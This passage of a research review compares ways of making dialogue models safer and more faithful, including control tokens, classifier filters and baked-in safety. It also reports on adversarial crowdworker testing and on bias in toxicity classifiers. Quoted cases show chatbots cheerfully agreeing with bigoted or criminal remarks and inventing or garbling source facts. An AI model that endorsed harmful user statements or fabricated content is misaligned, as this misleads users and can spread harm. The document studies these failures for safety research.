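The calibrator needed little information about the chatbot. A version that used only the chatbot's internal representation of the question did almost as well, and so did a separate language model given only the text. Some kinds of question, such as those starting with "who" or "which", were harder for the chatbot.

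### Staying faithful to a source

Developers can also give a chatbot a passage to base its reply on, as in Wizard of Wikipedia. But the people who wrote that dataset often added their own opinions and stories, and a chatbot that imitates their replies learns to make things up. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of the training replies used the first person, and a classifier judged that the passage fully supported only 23%.

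Rashkin and colleagues gave each training reply three tokens:

- The first-person token records whether the reply contains words such as "I" or "my".
- The overlap token is high, medium or low, depending on the share of the reply's words that also occur in the passage.
- The support token records whether a classifier judges that the reply follows from the passage.

In use, they always set the tokens to no first person, high overlap and supported. They also tried resampling, in which the chatbot generates up to ten replies and stops at the first that passes all three checks. This needs no tokens and no retraining. Human judges rated 100 replies from each version of T5, a Google language model, from 1 to 5:

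| Version | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain T5 | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Tokens | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Resampling | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Tokens and resampling | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The tokens made replies much more faithful to their sources but slightly less relevant, and the drop in relevance was statistically significant. For example, when a user said their poor balance made even riding a bike hard, a chatbot with tokens replied with a fact about unicycles in mountain biking.

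The human ratings matter because the automatic scores used the same three measures as the tokens. A separate human evaluation in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) agreed with those ratings. The controlled model's replies were the best supported by their sources, and replies written by people scored lower than the models' replies.

The three tokens also reinforced one another. Using only the token against the first person raised the share of T5's replies that the classifier judged supported from 44.4% to 65.1%, and using all three raised it to 89.4%. Replies without personal remarks also tend to stay closer to the passage, so the correlation between attributes helped here, whereas in See and colleagues' chatbot it was a problem because the specificity token suppressed questions.

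Even so, a reply can take its words from the passage and get the meaning wrong. One user asked whether George Foreman had invented the grill that carries his name. The passage credited the idea to Michael Boehm. A version of the language model GPT-2 with all three tokens answered, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Rashkin and colleagues note that a reply can also drop the word "not" and still overlap heavily with the passage. A reply that is faithful to its source can also repeat the source's errors.

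Rashkin and colleagues got a similar result without tokens by training T5 on only the 12,000 or so replies that passed all three checks, about a sixth of the data. On familiar topics, the classifier labelled 91.9% of this version's replies as supported, against 89.0% for the version with tokens and 94.0% for tokens with resampling. Tokens did make it possible to switch styles, since the same network could also produce the chattier replies left out of the filtered training data.

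## Did a "safe" token make ordinary replies less toxic?

In small chatbots trained with a "Safe" token from the start, the token more than halved the share of replies to Reddit threads that a classifier flagged as offensive. When Xu and colleagues added the token to the finished BST 2.7B, that share fell by only a fifth. The style token "calm" did better than "Safe". But the classifier that scored the replies was similar to the one that produced the training labels, and classifiers of this kind make systematic mistakes.

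### Making the labels and scoring the replies

Xu and colleagues' safety labels came from a classifier trained on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments, 8,000 offensive messages from earlier research on chatbot safety, and 16,000 messages that crowdworkers wrote to fool classifiers. All of these were single messages without surrounding conversation. The style labels came from an Image-Chat classifier like the one Smith and colleagues used.

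Xu and colleagues had each chatbot write the next reply in 2,000 Reddit threads and 2,000 ConvAI2 conversations from outside the training data. They checked the replies with an older safety classifier and a list of offensive words. The classifier flagged 16.5% of the human replies on Reddit and 3.9% of those in ConvAI2, where crowdworkers were told not to use toxic language.

### Small chatbots trained with tokens from the start

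The first experiment used 400-million-parameter networks that had only been pretrained on Reddit, with the tokens in place throughout. These are the results on Reddit threads:

| Token | Flagged by classifier | Contains a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| Safe | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Unsafe | 74.4% | 22.8% |
| Calm | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Casual | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Cheerful | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Neutral | 6.0% | 0.6% |
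| Formal | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Relaxed | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Angry | 65.7% | 55.8% |
| Hostile | 81.4% | 39.1% |
| Cruel | 85.9% | 37.2% |

Without a token, the network was about as offensive as the people it imitated. The gap between its replies with "Safe" and with "Unsafe" shows that it had learned what the tokens meant, though not perfectly.

After fine-tuning on crowdsourced conversations, all the rates were lower, but the styles compared in much the same way.

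### Why "calm" did better than "Safe"

Out of 2,000 replies, the classifier would have flagged about 76 under "calm" and 122 under "Safe". That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between "cheerful" and "Safe" is small enough that it could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the "Safe" label covers about five-sixths of what people write on Reddit, including sarcastic and heated replies that the classifier only narrowly labelled safe. A perfect "Safe" token would remove the other sixth and make each remaining reply about 1.2 times as likely, so the chatbot would still talk much like an ordinary Reddit user. A network that learns the boundary between safe and unsafe imprecisely will sometimes produce unsafe replies. The same imprecision does less harm with calm replies, because most of them are far from that boundary.

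Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and "calm" did better than "Safe" only by the classifier's count. By the word list, "Safe" did better, with 0.9% against 2.0%. Offensive words are probably the easiest clue to a safety label, so the network would learn to avoid them under "Safe". Style labels aren't as directly connected to swearing. People can be relaxed and swear a lot, which may be why "relaxed" more than doubled the share of replies with a listed word.

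It is also unclear whether "calm" makes ordinary conversation worse. A chatbot can avoid offence by saying little of substance, which these rates don't measure.

### Adding the token to a finished chatbot

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter model with the safety token. On Reddit threads, "Safe" lowered the share of flagged replies from 10.0% to 8.0% (from about 200 replies to 160). In ConvAI2 conversations, the share fell from 1.8% to 0.5% (from about 36 replies to 10). F1 was essentially unchanged, at 18.5 compared with 18.2 for the original model.

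Banning the words on a published list while the chatbot wrote its replies worked just as well on Reddit threads, lowering the rate to 7.9%. This needed no retraining, but it hardly changed the rate in ConvAI2.

The two experiments can't show whether it is better to introduce a token early, because the models differed in size and training data too. The larger model also started with a lower rate of flagged replies, since fine-tuning on polite conversations had already cut its rate on Reddit threads from 19.3% to 10.0%.

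The training data may explain much of the difference. If a share p of replies is labelled "Unsafe", knowing the label can lower the summed loss for a whole reply, on average, by at most

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy of the safe/unsafe label is 0.45 nats for Reddit, where 16.5% of examples are unsafe, and 0.16 nats for ConvAI2, where 3.9% are. If the token was learned from polite crowdsourced conversations like those in ConvAI2, the network had few unsafe examples to learn from and little to gain from using the token.

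The results fit this explanation. The safe token removed nearly three quarters of the flagged replies in ConvAI2 but only a fifth on Reddit, as if the model had learned to be safe mainly in polite conversations. The neutral gender token, added to the same model in the same way, roughly halved the Reddit rate, so fine-tuning can have a larger effect there.

Xu and colleagues called their results for style and safety tokens inconclusive. Baked-in safety lowered the Reddit rate to 0.9%, but the chatbot changed the subject in 66% of its replies. Xu and colleagues' project page has two classifiers to download but lists no chatbot with a safety token.

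### Styles in conversations about pictures

*Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* reports a similar test on a version of BlenderBot that could discuss pictures. The chatbot either commented on a picture first or replied to a person's comment on it. The person's comment was in a positive or a negative style. The table shows the share of the chatbot's messages that a safety classifier flagged:

| Token | First comment | Reply to a positive comment | Reply to a negative comment |
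|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 3.3% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Relaxed | 16.9% | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Angry | 79.5% | 67.1% | 62.6% |
| Cruel | 98.8% | 77.6% | 73.7% |
| Positive/neutral | 16.9% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Negative | 67.2% | 31.0% | 31.1% |

(The last two rows come from a version of the chatbot that mostly trained with these general labels instead of specific styles.)

The styles rank in the same order as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and "relaxed" is again much worse than "cheerful". The general "positive/neutral" token was about five times as likely as "cheerful" to produce a flagged first comment. This supports the idea that broad labels protect less well, although the two figures come from different versions of the chatbot.

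The chatbot also partly matched the user's tone, even when the token was fixed. Under the positive and neutral tokens, the classifier flagged replies to negative comments 1.6 to 1.9 times as often as replies to positive ones.

### Tokens compared with further training on clean text

Two other teams compared tokens with further training on clean text alone, and the token lost both times.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first halves of 100,000 sentences from the web and had it continue each one 25 times. They rated the continuations with Perspective, Alphabet's toxicity-scoring service, which defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

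The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, so these rates are much higher than a rate per reply would be.

| Version | After a non-toxic opening | After a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| "Nontoxic" token | 44% | 84% |
| Ban on listed words | 43% | 81% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |

The token did no better than the word ban, but its training data put it at a disadvantage. Gehman and colleagues trained it on about 150,000 documents chosen at random from a collection in which only 2.1% were toxic. That gave roughly 3,000 toxic examples, and "nontoxic" meant little more than "ordinary web text". By the formula above, the label could lower the summed loss for a whole document by only about 0.1, spread over more than 128 tokens.

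The clean text, by contrast, came from the least toxic 2% of documents. None of these scored above 0.032 on Perspective's scale of 0 to 1, while the paper's usual cutoff for "toxic" was 0.5. The experiment therefore compared a loose label with a very strict selection. A token for the cleanest 2% would have been a fairer comparison, but Gehman and colleagues did not test one.

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, ran a test closer to Xu and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit, on about 250,000 threads that a classifier had labelled. They then had it reply to 500 threads in which the last comment was offensive:

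| Version | Flagged as offensive | Contains profanity | Agrees with the last comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 29.6% | 5.6% | 13.8% |
| "Safe" token | 29.6% | 9.4% | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies only | 16.0% | 4.0% | 18.4% |

The token had no effect on the share of flagged replies, and it made profanity more common. This is probably because fine-tuning with tokens brought back offensive language that DialoGPT's developers had reduced by removing threads with offensive phrases from its original training data. If the network learned the token only partly, some of that language would also appear under "Safe". A shortage of unsafe examples can't be the reason, because about 100,000 of the training replies were offensive.

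Baheti and colleagues got better results with a token for replies that neither agree nor disagree with the last comment, lowering the share of flagged replies to 17.4%. But the training threads for this token contained only safe comments, so the improvement may have come from the clean data.

A safety label based only on the reply can miss agreement with a harmful message, such as BST 2.7B's cheerful answer to the thief in the park. People on Reddit agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they replied to, but with only 13% of the safe ones, perhaps because those who disagree tend not to reply. Chatbots learn this habit, and BlenderBot often answered offensive comments with phrases such as "I know, right?" *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control* (2023) therefore argues that a chatbot should be free to agree with a harmless remark but not with an offensive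 one. Its method uses one learned control for toxicity and another for agreement, and the network sets the agreement control according to what the user has written.

### Can the scores be trusted?

Xu and colleagues' scores for "Safe" have much the same weakness as Smith and colleagues' style scores. The scorer's training data overlapped with the labeller's, so the two are likely to miss some of the same insults. In the earlier invented example, a perfectly trained "Safe" token left 3.9% of replies unsafe, but a scorer that missed everything the labeller missed would put the figure at 0%.

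Xu and colleagues refused to rely on automatic scores for two-stage models, because the result would depend on how similar the two classifiers were. They considered the scores reasonable for chatbots that don't run a classifier while in use, including those with the "Safe" token. The labels for "calm" came from a style classifier trained on different data, so "calm" got the better score without the benefit of shared blind spots.

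The word list's results often contradict the classifier's. On Reddit threads, the classifier flagged 21.4% of DialoGPT's replies and 8.0% of GPT-2's, while the word list flagged only 0.1% of DialoGPT's and 5.7% of GPT-2's. The gap was even wider in the conversations about pictures, where the classifier flagged 98.8% of first comments under "cruel" and the word list flagged 0.06%.

Word lists miss a lot because an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words. When Xu and colleagues banned the listed words, the classifier still flagged 7.9% to 9.1% of replies. But the classifier is also unreliable. It flagged 35.8% of the first comments that people wrote about pictures, and some of those were probably gloomy or critical rather than offensive.

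False alarms matter most when few replies are actually offensive. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, more than half of the 1.8% that it flagged for BST 2.7B in ConvAI2 conversations would be mistakes. Part of the drop to 0.5% might then have come from the chatbot writing fewer harmless replies that the classifier wrongly flags.

Classifiers also do worse on machine-written text. When Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective by hand, they agreed with it on 88% of web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's texts. Baheti and colleagues' best classifier scored 71 out of 100 for detecting offensive messages overall, but 49 on DialoGPT's replies, many of which were incoherent.

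Xu and colleagues used human judges for safety only in conversations designed to provoke the chatbot, and did not test the "Safe" token there. The closest check is therefore Baheti and colleagues' human evaluation, which included a version of DialoGPT with tokens for both safety and neutrality. The classifier labeled 20.6% of this version's replies offensive, compared with 29.6% for plain DialoGPT. Human annotators, who rated replies to 250 of the threads, labeled 22.8% and 26.0% offensive. This difference is about a third of the one measured by the classifier, and is small enough that it could easily be chance.

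### Bias against African American English

Some classifier errors mainly affect particular groups of people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive language. They used the words in each tweet to estimate whether it was in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many African Americans speak, or in English more typical of white users.

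A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For a classifier trained on the second, the rates of wrongly labelling tweets as abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%. Perspective had the same fault. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% but gave "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing in African American English.

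Part of the bias came from the people who made the labels. In an experiment, crowdworkers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race.

Other researchers found the same bias in more datasets and in newer classifiers. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found the bias in all five. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier. On average, its toxicity scores were 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high.

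*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews further evidence of bias in toxicity ratings. Annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A widely used toxicity scorer also rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

A safety token would pass this bias on to the chatbot. A labeller with the error rates in Sap and colleagues' first collection would label 53.7% of harmless replies in African American English "Safe", compared with 91.0% of those in white-aligned English. A chatbot trained perfectly on these labels would favour replies in proportion to how often they were labelled "Safe", so the token would make harmless African American English about 41% rarer relative to harmless white-aligned English. A scorer with the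 same bias would count that loss as an improvement in safety.

Xu and colleagues did not report how their token affected dialect, so the size of the effect is unknown. Deleting flagged examples carries the same risk. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering training data with Perspective could remove text by African American authors and make models work worse for people who are not white.

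## Did the tokens hold up against hostile users?

The tokens gave no measurable protection against people who set out to provoke a chatbot. In Xu and colleagues' hardest test, human judges found 55.0% of BST 2.7B's replies acceptable without a token and 55.6% with the gender-neutral token. The "calm" token did no better than no token. Screening the chatbot's messages with a separate classifier raised the share to as much as 96.6%.

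### Collecting hostile conversations

Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat with a bot and try to provoke unsafe replies. Each conversation ran to about 14 messages. The worker marked each of the bot's messages as safe or unsafe and, for the unsafe ones, guessed how much of the population would object. Three other people then checked the labels.

The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) data has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. The crowdworkers' offensive messages were mostly hate speech, personal attacks or remarks that offend without swearing. The bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of inoffensive ones.

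Workers got better at the task with practice. They also drew more unsafe replies later in a conversation, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the workers finding that particular bot's weak points.

To compare chatbots on equal terms, the researchers set aside 180 conversations, 30 with each of six chatbots. They cut each conversation short, had every chatbot in the comparison write the next reply, and asked three people to judge whether it was safe. The six included plain BST 2.7B and the version with the gender-neutral token, but not the versions with style tokens. The style-token versions therefore faced attacks that workers had aimed at other bots, not attacks adapted to their own weaknesses. A determined user might get more unsafe replies from them than the scores suggest.

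### How the tokens did

The last column shows the share of replies that, by the judges' guess, more than half the population would consider unsafe.

| Version | Acceptable | Unsafe to most people |
|---|---|---|
| BST 2.7B | 55.0% | 12.2% |
| BST 2.7B, gender-neutral token | 55.6% | 13.9% |
| 400M model, no token | 62.2% | 12.8% |
| 400M model, "calm" | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| 400M model, "hostile" | 21.1% | 40.6% |

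The gender-neutral token gained one acceptable reply out of 180, and "calm" lost four. With so few replies, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 180) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 percentage points either way, so neither difference means anything.

The test is still large enough to rule out improvements as big as those these tokens brought on ordinary Reddit threads. There, "calm" cut the share of flagged replies by about three quarters, and the same cut here would have raised the share of acceptable replies to about 91%. The gender-neutral token roughly halved the share of flagged replies on Reddit, which here would have made about 78% of replies acceptable.

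The tokens didn't appear to help while workers were collecting the data either. Workers drew offensive replies from BST 2.7B 29.4% of the time, from the "calm" version 34.0% and from the gender-neutral version 40.1%. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking the bots by these figures, because the workers differed in skill and gained experience as the collection went on.

The researchers called their results "inconclusive", which is reasonable partly because the human test left out the "Safe" token. The "hostile" result shows clearly enough that a token could make the chatbot much worse under attack, although none of the tokens tested made it better.

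### How a polite reply can be unsafe

In one test conversation, a user says that old people are gross. BST 2.7B agrees, then adds that it likes to go to the park and play with its dogs. The reply is friendly in tone, but it is unsafe because it agrees with the user.

*SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) calls a chatbot's agreement with a user's harmful remark the "yea-sayer effect" and distinguishes it from producing harmful content unprompted. A control token based on the reply alone does nothing against this effect and may make it worse. Suppose people answer a hateful remark with friendly agreement 40% of the time, a neutral comment 40% of the time and an insult 20% of the time. A labeller that reads only the reply flags the insults. If the chatbot learns the "Safe" token perfectly, the insults disappear and agreement rises from 40% to 50%.

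Classifiers can also flag objections as offensive, because objections often repeat the offensive wording. In *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of a chatbot to push back against harmful remarks. One disagreed with 38.7% of offensive Reddit comments, and a classifier flagged 19.3% of its replies as offensive. The other disagreed with 14.8%, and 6.0% of its replies were flagged. Kim and colleagues suspect that the classifier was mistaking disapproval for offence. If a labeller makes this mistake in the training data, the chatbot learns to avoid objecting when given the "Safe" token.

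Automatic scoring can also miss many unacceptable replies. *SAFETYKIT* applied a word list, a safety classifier and the toxicity scorer Perspective to replies to the same 180 conversations. At least one of the three flagged 23.3% of BST 2.7B's replies, but Xu and colleagues' judges had found 45.0% unacceptable. The low rates for "Safe" and "calm" on Reddit threads came from similar tools, so they are weak evidence of how often the chatbot agreed with something vile.

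### Tokens for staying neutral

Baheti and colleagues tried to control agreement directly. They built a dataset called ToxiChat from 2,000 Reddit threads, adding replies from DialoGPT and from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI language model. Five crowdworkers read each thread and marked every message as offensive or safe, and as agreeing with, disagreeing with or neutral towards each earlier message.

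They trained one classifier for offensiveness and one for agreement, then used them to label replies from a pool of 5 million other threads, keeping only the more confident labels. They used these replies to train versions of DialoGPT with a token for offensiveness, a token for agreement, or both. The agreement token had only two values, "agree" and "neutral", because the researchers found only about 10,000 confident examples of disagreement and discarded them as too few. The token could therefore steer the chatbot toward neutral replies but not toward disagreement.

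In the test on 500 Reddit threads described earlier, the "Safe" token alone made DialoGPT more likely to agree with an offensive comment, as expected from the example above. Using both tokens, set to safe and neutral, lowered the share of replies the classifier labeled as agreeing from 13.8% for plain DialoGPT to 11.4%. Fine-tuning only on safe, neutral replies, without control tokens, lowered it to 9.0%.

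Human annotators then judged four chatbots on 250 of these threads:

| Version | Offensive | Agrees | Disagrees | Plausible reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 65.2% |
| Both tokens | 22.8% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 84.0% |
| Fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 77.2% |
| BlenderBot | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 91.2% |

The tokens' effect on agreement vanished. The agreement classifier had labelled too many replies neutral, and it scored only 0.53 out of 1 on its own test data. Fine-tuning on selected replies did better, although its four-point drop in agreement is within the margin of error for 250 threads. BlenderBot was the least offensive of the four chatbots but agreed the most, so a chatbot that rarely uses offensive language may still agree with a bigot.

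In this test, ordinary Reddit users were being offensive to one another, and nobody was trying to trick a bot. The test is milder than Xu and colleagues' in that respect, but the tokens still had little effect.

*Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control* reports a follow-up on ToxiChat that tested a better label, using learned prefixes. A prefix is a short list of learned numbers that steers a network much as a token does, while the rest of the network stays fixed. One pair of prefixes stood for "safe" and "unsafe", and "unsafe" included any reply that supported an offensive comment, as a developer would want. With the "safe" prefix, the average score for supporting offensive comments still rose from 0.253 to 0.324.

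The network had only about 1,000 training examples, and an automatic tool produced the scores. But the failure is consistent with what See and colleagues found for relatedness, which also depends on the message before the reply. The paper's method of making the agreement control depend on the user's message lowered the score to 0.225.

### Two methods that did better

The first is a two-stage model. A safety classifier checks the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply, and if it flags either one, the system sends a stock reply instead. Xu and colleagues mostly used a stock reply that changes the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, picked at random. For example, the system replied to the man who said he took people's things in the park by suggesting they talk about Cheetos.

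Checking the user's message avoids much of the difficulty with context. The classifier flags the slur itself, so it doesn't need to detect that a friendly reply endorses it.

The second method, baked-in safety, uses the classifier only during training. Wherever the classifier flags a training reply or the message before it, the researchers replace the reply with a change of subject. They then train the chatbot in the usual way. This teaches the chatbot when to give a reply that wasn't in the original data, whereas a control token can only shift the balance among replies that people actually gave, including the agreeable ones.

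The table compares both methods with BST 2.7B. "Preferred" is the share of judges who would rather have a long conversation with the safer version than with BST 2.7B. The last column shows how often the chatbot changed the subject in friendly conversations.

| Version | Acceptable | Preferred | Changed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baked-in safety | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in safety, second classifier | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |
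| Two-stage, topic filter only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Two-stage, safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Two-stage, classifier trained on BAD | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Two-stage, BAD classifier and topic filter | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

The topic filter is another classifier that steers the chatbot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. Adding it to the BAD classifier made four more of the 180 replies safe, too few to show that it helped. Used alone, it was the only method in the table that judges clearly liked less than BST 2.7B. A version that combined it with the ordinary safety classifier changed the subject just as often but tied with BST 2.7B, 50 to 50, which Xu and colleagues could not explain.

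The ties in the "Preferred" column are weaker evidence than they look. With the BAD classifier, the chatbot changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies to friendly people, so the judges were almost always comparing BST 2.7B with itself. The judges didn't see how it responds when someone raises a painful or controversial subject in good faith. Kim and colleagues object that stock replies disrupt conversations and can prevent harmless discussion of race or gender.

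The safety scores also need careful reading because a change of subject counts as acceptable, so a chatbot that did nothing else would score close to 100%. The best classifier had an advantage too, since it was trained on conversations that the same project had collected in the same way, mostly with the same bots. On the BAD test data it scored 80.8 for detecting unsafe messages, against about 61 for classifiers without this training. A version that was given only one message at a time still scored 78.3, so most of the gain came from the adversarial examples and little from reading the earlier conversation.

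Even this classifier let some unsafe replies through. When a user asked the chatbot whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, it said that was a tough question and asked what the user would do.

### The case for safety inside the model

Two-stage models performed best by a wide margin. Xu and colleagues still argued for building safety into the chatbot itself. A separate classifier takes extra computing power and makes a published model harder to share, and anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. They also thought a chatbot should eventually understand when it is saying something unsafe.

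A control token meets the first two points, but its "Unsafe" setting, which baked-in safety lacks, creates a new version of the third.

The chatbot has to learn when to change the subject, and it learned this imperfectly. When the same two classifiers screened messages directly, the shares of acceptable replies were 87.2% and 83.9%, compared with 75.6% and 78.3% when the researchers used them to rewrite the training data. Giving the rewritten examples more weight made the chatbot safer but more evasive. On Reddit threads, with the lightest weighting, 7.5% of its replies were flagged and it almost never changed the subject. With a middle weighting, 3.3% were flagged and it changed the subject 29.3% of the time. With the heaviest, which the researchers used in the human test, 0.9% were flagged and it changed the subject in about two thirds of replies.

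A version trained this way from the start changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit threads, but only 68.3% of its replies to the hostile crowdworkers were acceptable. It may have learned to recognize Reddit threads better than unsafe messages.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, found a remedy for the evasiveness. Their data came from the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3, about 30% of which were adversarial or toxic. In the most hostile group, a classifier rated 64.2% of replies from a 3-billion-parameter version as safe. Training the model to give a single stock reply raised this to 99.4%, but the chatbot then used the reply everywhere, and this training reduced an automatic quality score from 90.4% to 39.7%.

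The researchers then varied the stock reply so that it named the subject the user had raised. They also added training examples that penalized the chatbot for giving it in safe conversations. Quality returned to 90.4%, and a classifier judged 99.6% of replies in the hostile group safe. The safety figure is probably an overestimate, because the researchers had used the same classifier to find unsafe examples for training. They still kept a safety classifier on top of the finished chatbot.

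Their data also gives a reason for caution about success on BAD. BlenderBot 3's original classifier scored 80.5 on the BAD data but 51.4 on messages from the public. Part of that gap arises because the unsafe replies in the public data were ones the classifier had already missed. But the public may also attack chatbots in ways that paid crowdworkers don't.

### Did anyone repeat the comparison?

Later researchers reused the data but did not retest the tokens. *SAFETYKIT* ran the 180 conversations on five chatbots, none of which used a control token. Kim and colleagues repeated Baheti's Reddit test on newer chatbots but left out the token versions. The 2023 study of BlenderBot 3 retested baked-in safety but did not compare it with a token. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023), Meade, Gella and colleagues measured safety mainly with a classifier trained on BAD and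 mentioned control signals only as earlier work.

The prefix experiment on ToxiChat comes closest to a replication, but it used a different kind of control and no human judges. Nobody seems to have tested the "Safe" token itself on the 180 conversations.

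## Why did chatbot developers stop relying on control tokens?

Developers may have stopped using control tokens because other methods worked better, or because chatbots changed in ways that made a fixed list of labels unnecessary. For safety, the first explanation is partly right. Control tokens worked less well than training on clean text in two direct tests, and the two tokens that Xu and colleagues tested under attack did far worse than a separate classifier.

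Control tokens did reasonably well in direct tests of style. They beat PPLM at controlling 217 styles, and in Zhang, Wu and Zhu's test they produced arbitrary emotions more reliably than ChatGPT did with a written instruction. Developers probably stopped relying on them for style because language models learned to follow requests for which nobody had prepared a label.

There is little direct evidence after about 2021, because researchers who proposed new safety methods mostly compared them with one another. The tests of LaMDA, DIRECTOR, LOT and the method from Meade and colleagues, all described below, did not include a control token.

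### What BlenderBot 2 and 3 used for safety

BlenderBot 2, released in 2021, still had a safety label, but it came after the reply. According to ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, the developers trained the chatbot to end any unsafe reply with a marker meaning "potentially unsafe". The surrounding software could then detect the marker and send a harmless reply instead.

In hostile conversations, at least one of three automatic tools flagged 5.0% of BlenderBot 2's replies, compared with 23.3% for the original BlenderBot. BlenderBot 2's training data included the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, which contains this kind of attack. ParlAI still advised developers to add a separate safety layer.

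Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that they dropped baked-in safety and relied on a separate safety classifier because their evaluations had found the classifier safer and no less engaging. They cite Xu and colleagues' 2020 experiments, so a direct comparison did influence a released product. Those experiments compared two-stage models with baked-in safety, but did not compare either with a "Safe" token.

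The classifier and a list of offensive words screened both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. If either flagged something, the chatbot changed the subject. Separate checks detected mentions of self-harm and medical topics such as covid, and the chatbot answered these with prewritten messages. The developers also trained the chatbot on conversations in which a speaker responds gracefully after being told that a remark was offensive.

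Without these filters, the 175-billion-parameter version was not very safe. Automatic tools flagged 27.8% of its replies in hostile conversations. On the public website, with the filters on, users marked only 0.16% of its messages as rude or inappropriate. But users gave feedback of any kind on only about 7% of messages, so they probably left some rude ones unmarked.

BlenderBot 3 still used control tokens, but to select which task its single network should do. The tasks were deciding whether to search the internet, writing the search query, picking out useful facts, summarizing what the user had said for later, and writing the reply. Other tokens marked the facts and memories that the network should use. Shuster and colleagues describe no tokens for safety or style.

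They also summarize a comparison of ways to learn from users' feedback. One method, which used control codes to learn from written comments, raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies from 33.2% to 37.0%. DIRECTOR, which learned from thumbs up and thumbs down, raised it to 37.8%. Because the two methods learned from different feedback and neither was used to control safety or style, the comparison provides little evidence about the tokens in earlier chatbots.

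A filter can also suit a commercial product. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) reports a test that the chatbot company Chai Research ran on its own app. The researchers list controllable generation as one of three routes to safety, but they tested only the other two, clean training data and a moderation filter. They trained a chatbot on replies that users had edited, then gave it to some new users with the filter and to others without it. After 30 days, about 5% more users had come back to the filtered version. The paper gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error, so the gain may be chance, but there is no sign that the filter drove people away.

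### Writing the reply first and scoring it afterwards

Google's chatbot LaMDA made more use of labels that come after the reply. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) describes a family of models with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to a LaMDA model, sometimes trying to provoke it, and others rated its replies for safety. To measure quality, raters judged whether each reply made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting.

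The researchers turned each rating into a training example consisting of the conversation, the reply, the name of a quality and a score of 0 or 1. For example, a harmless answer to "What's up?" would be followed by the word "unsafe" and a 0. The training loss covered only the score.

Training the network to predict only the label avoids two weaknesses of control tokens. A token in front of the reply improves the prediction of each word only slightly, so training gives the network only a weak signal to learn it. When the network predicts only the label, the whole loss depends on getting the label right. The loss also excludes the words of the reply, so the network can learn from an unsafe reply without learning to write it, and there is no "Unsafe" setting for someone to switch on.

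In use, LaMDA generates several candidate replies and estimates the score of each. It discards those whose estimated safety is below a threshold, then sends the one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a user says, "I love Eurovision", and the candidate replies are "Me too" and "Me too. I love Eurovision songs". If the first reply's three probabilities are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, its weighted total is 3.00. If the second reply's are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20, its weighted total is 3.70, so LaMDA sends the second. Scoring takes little extra computation because the network has already processed the conversation and the reply, and only needs to process the name of each quality.

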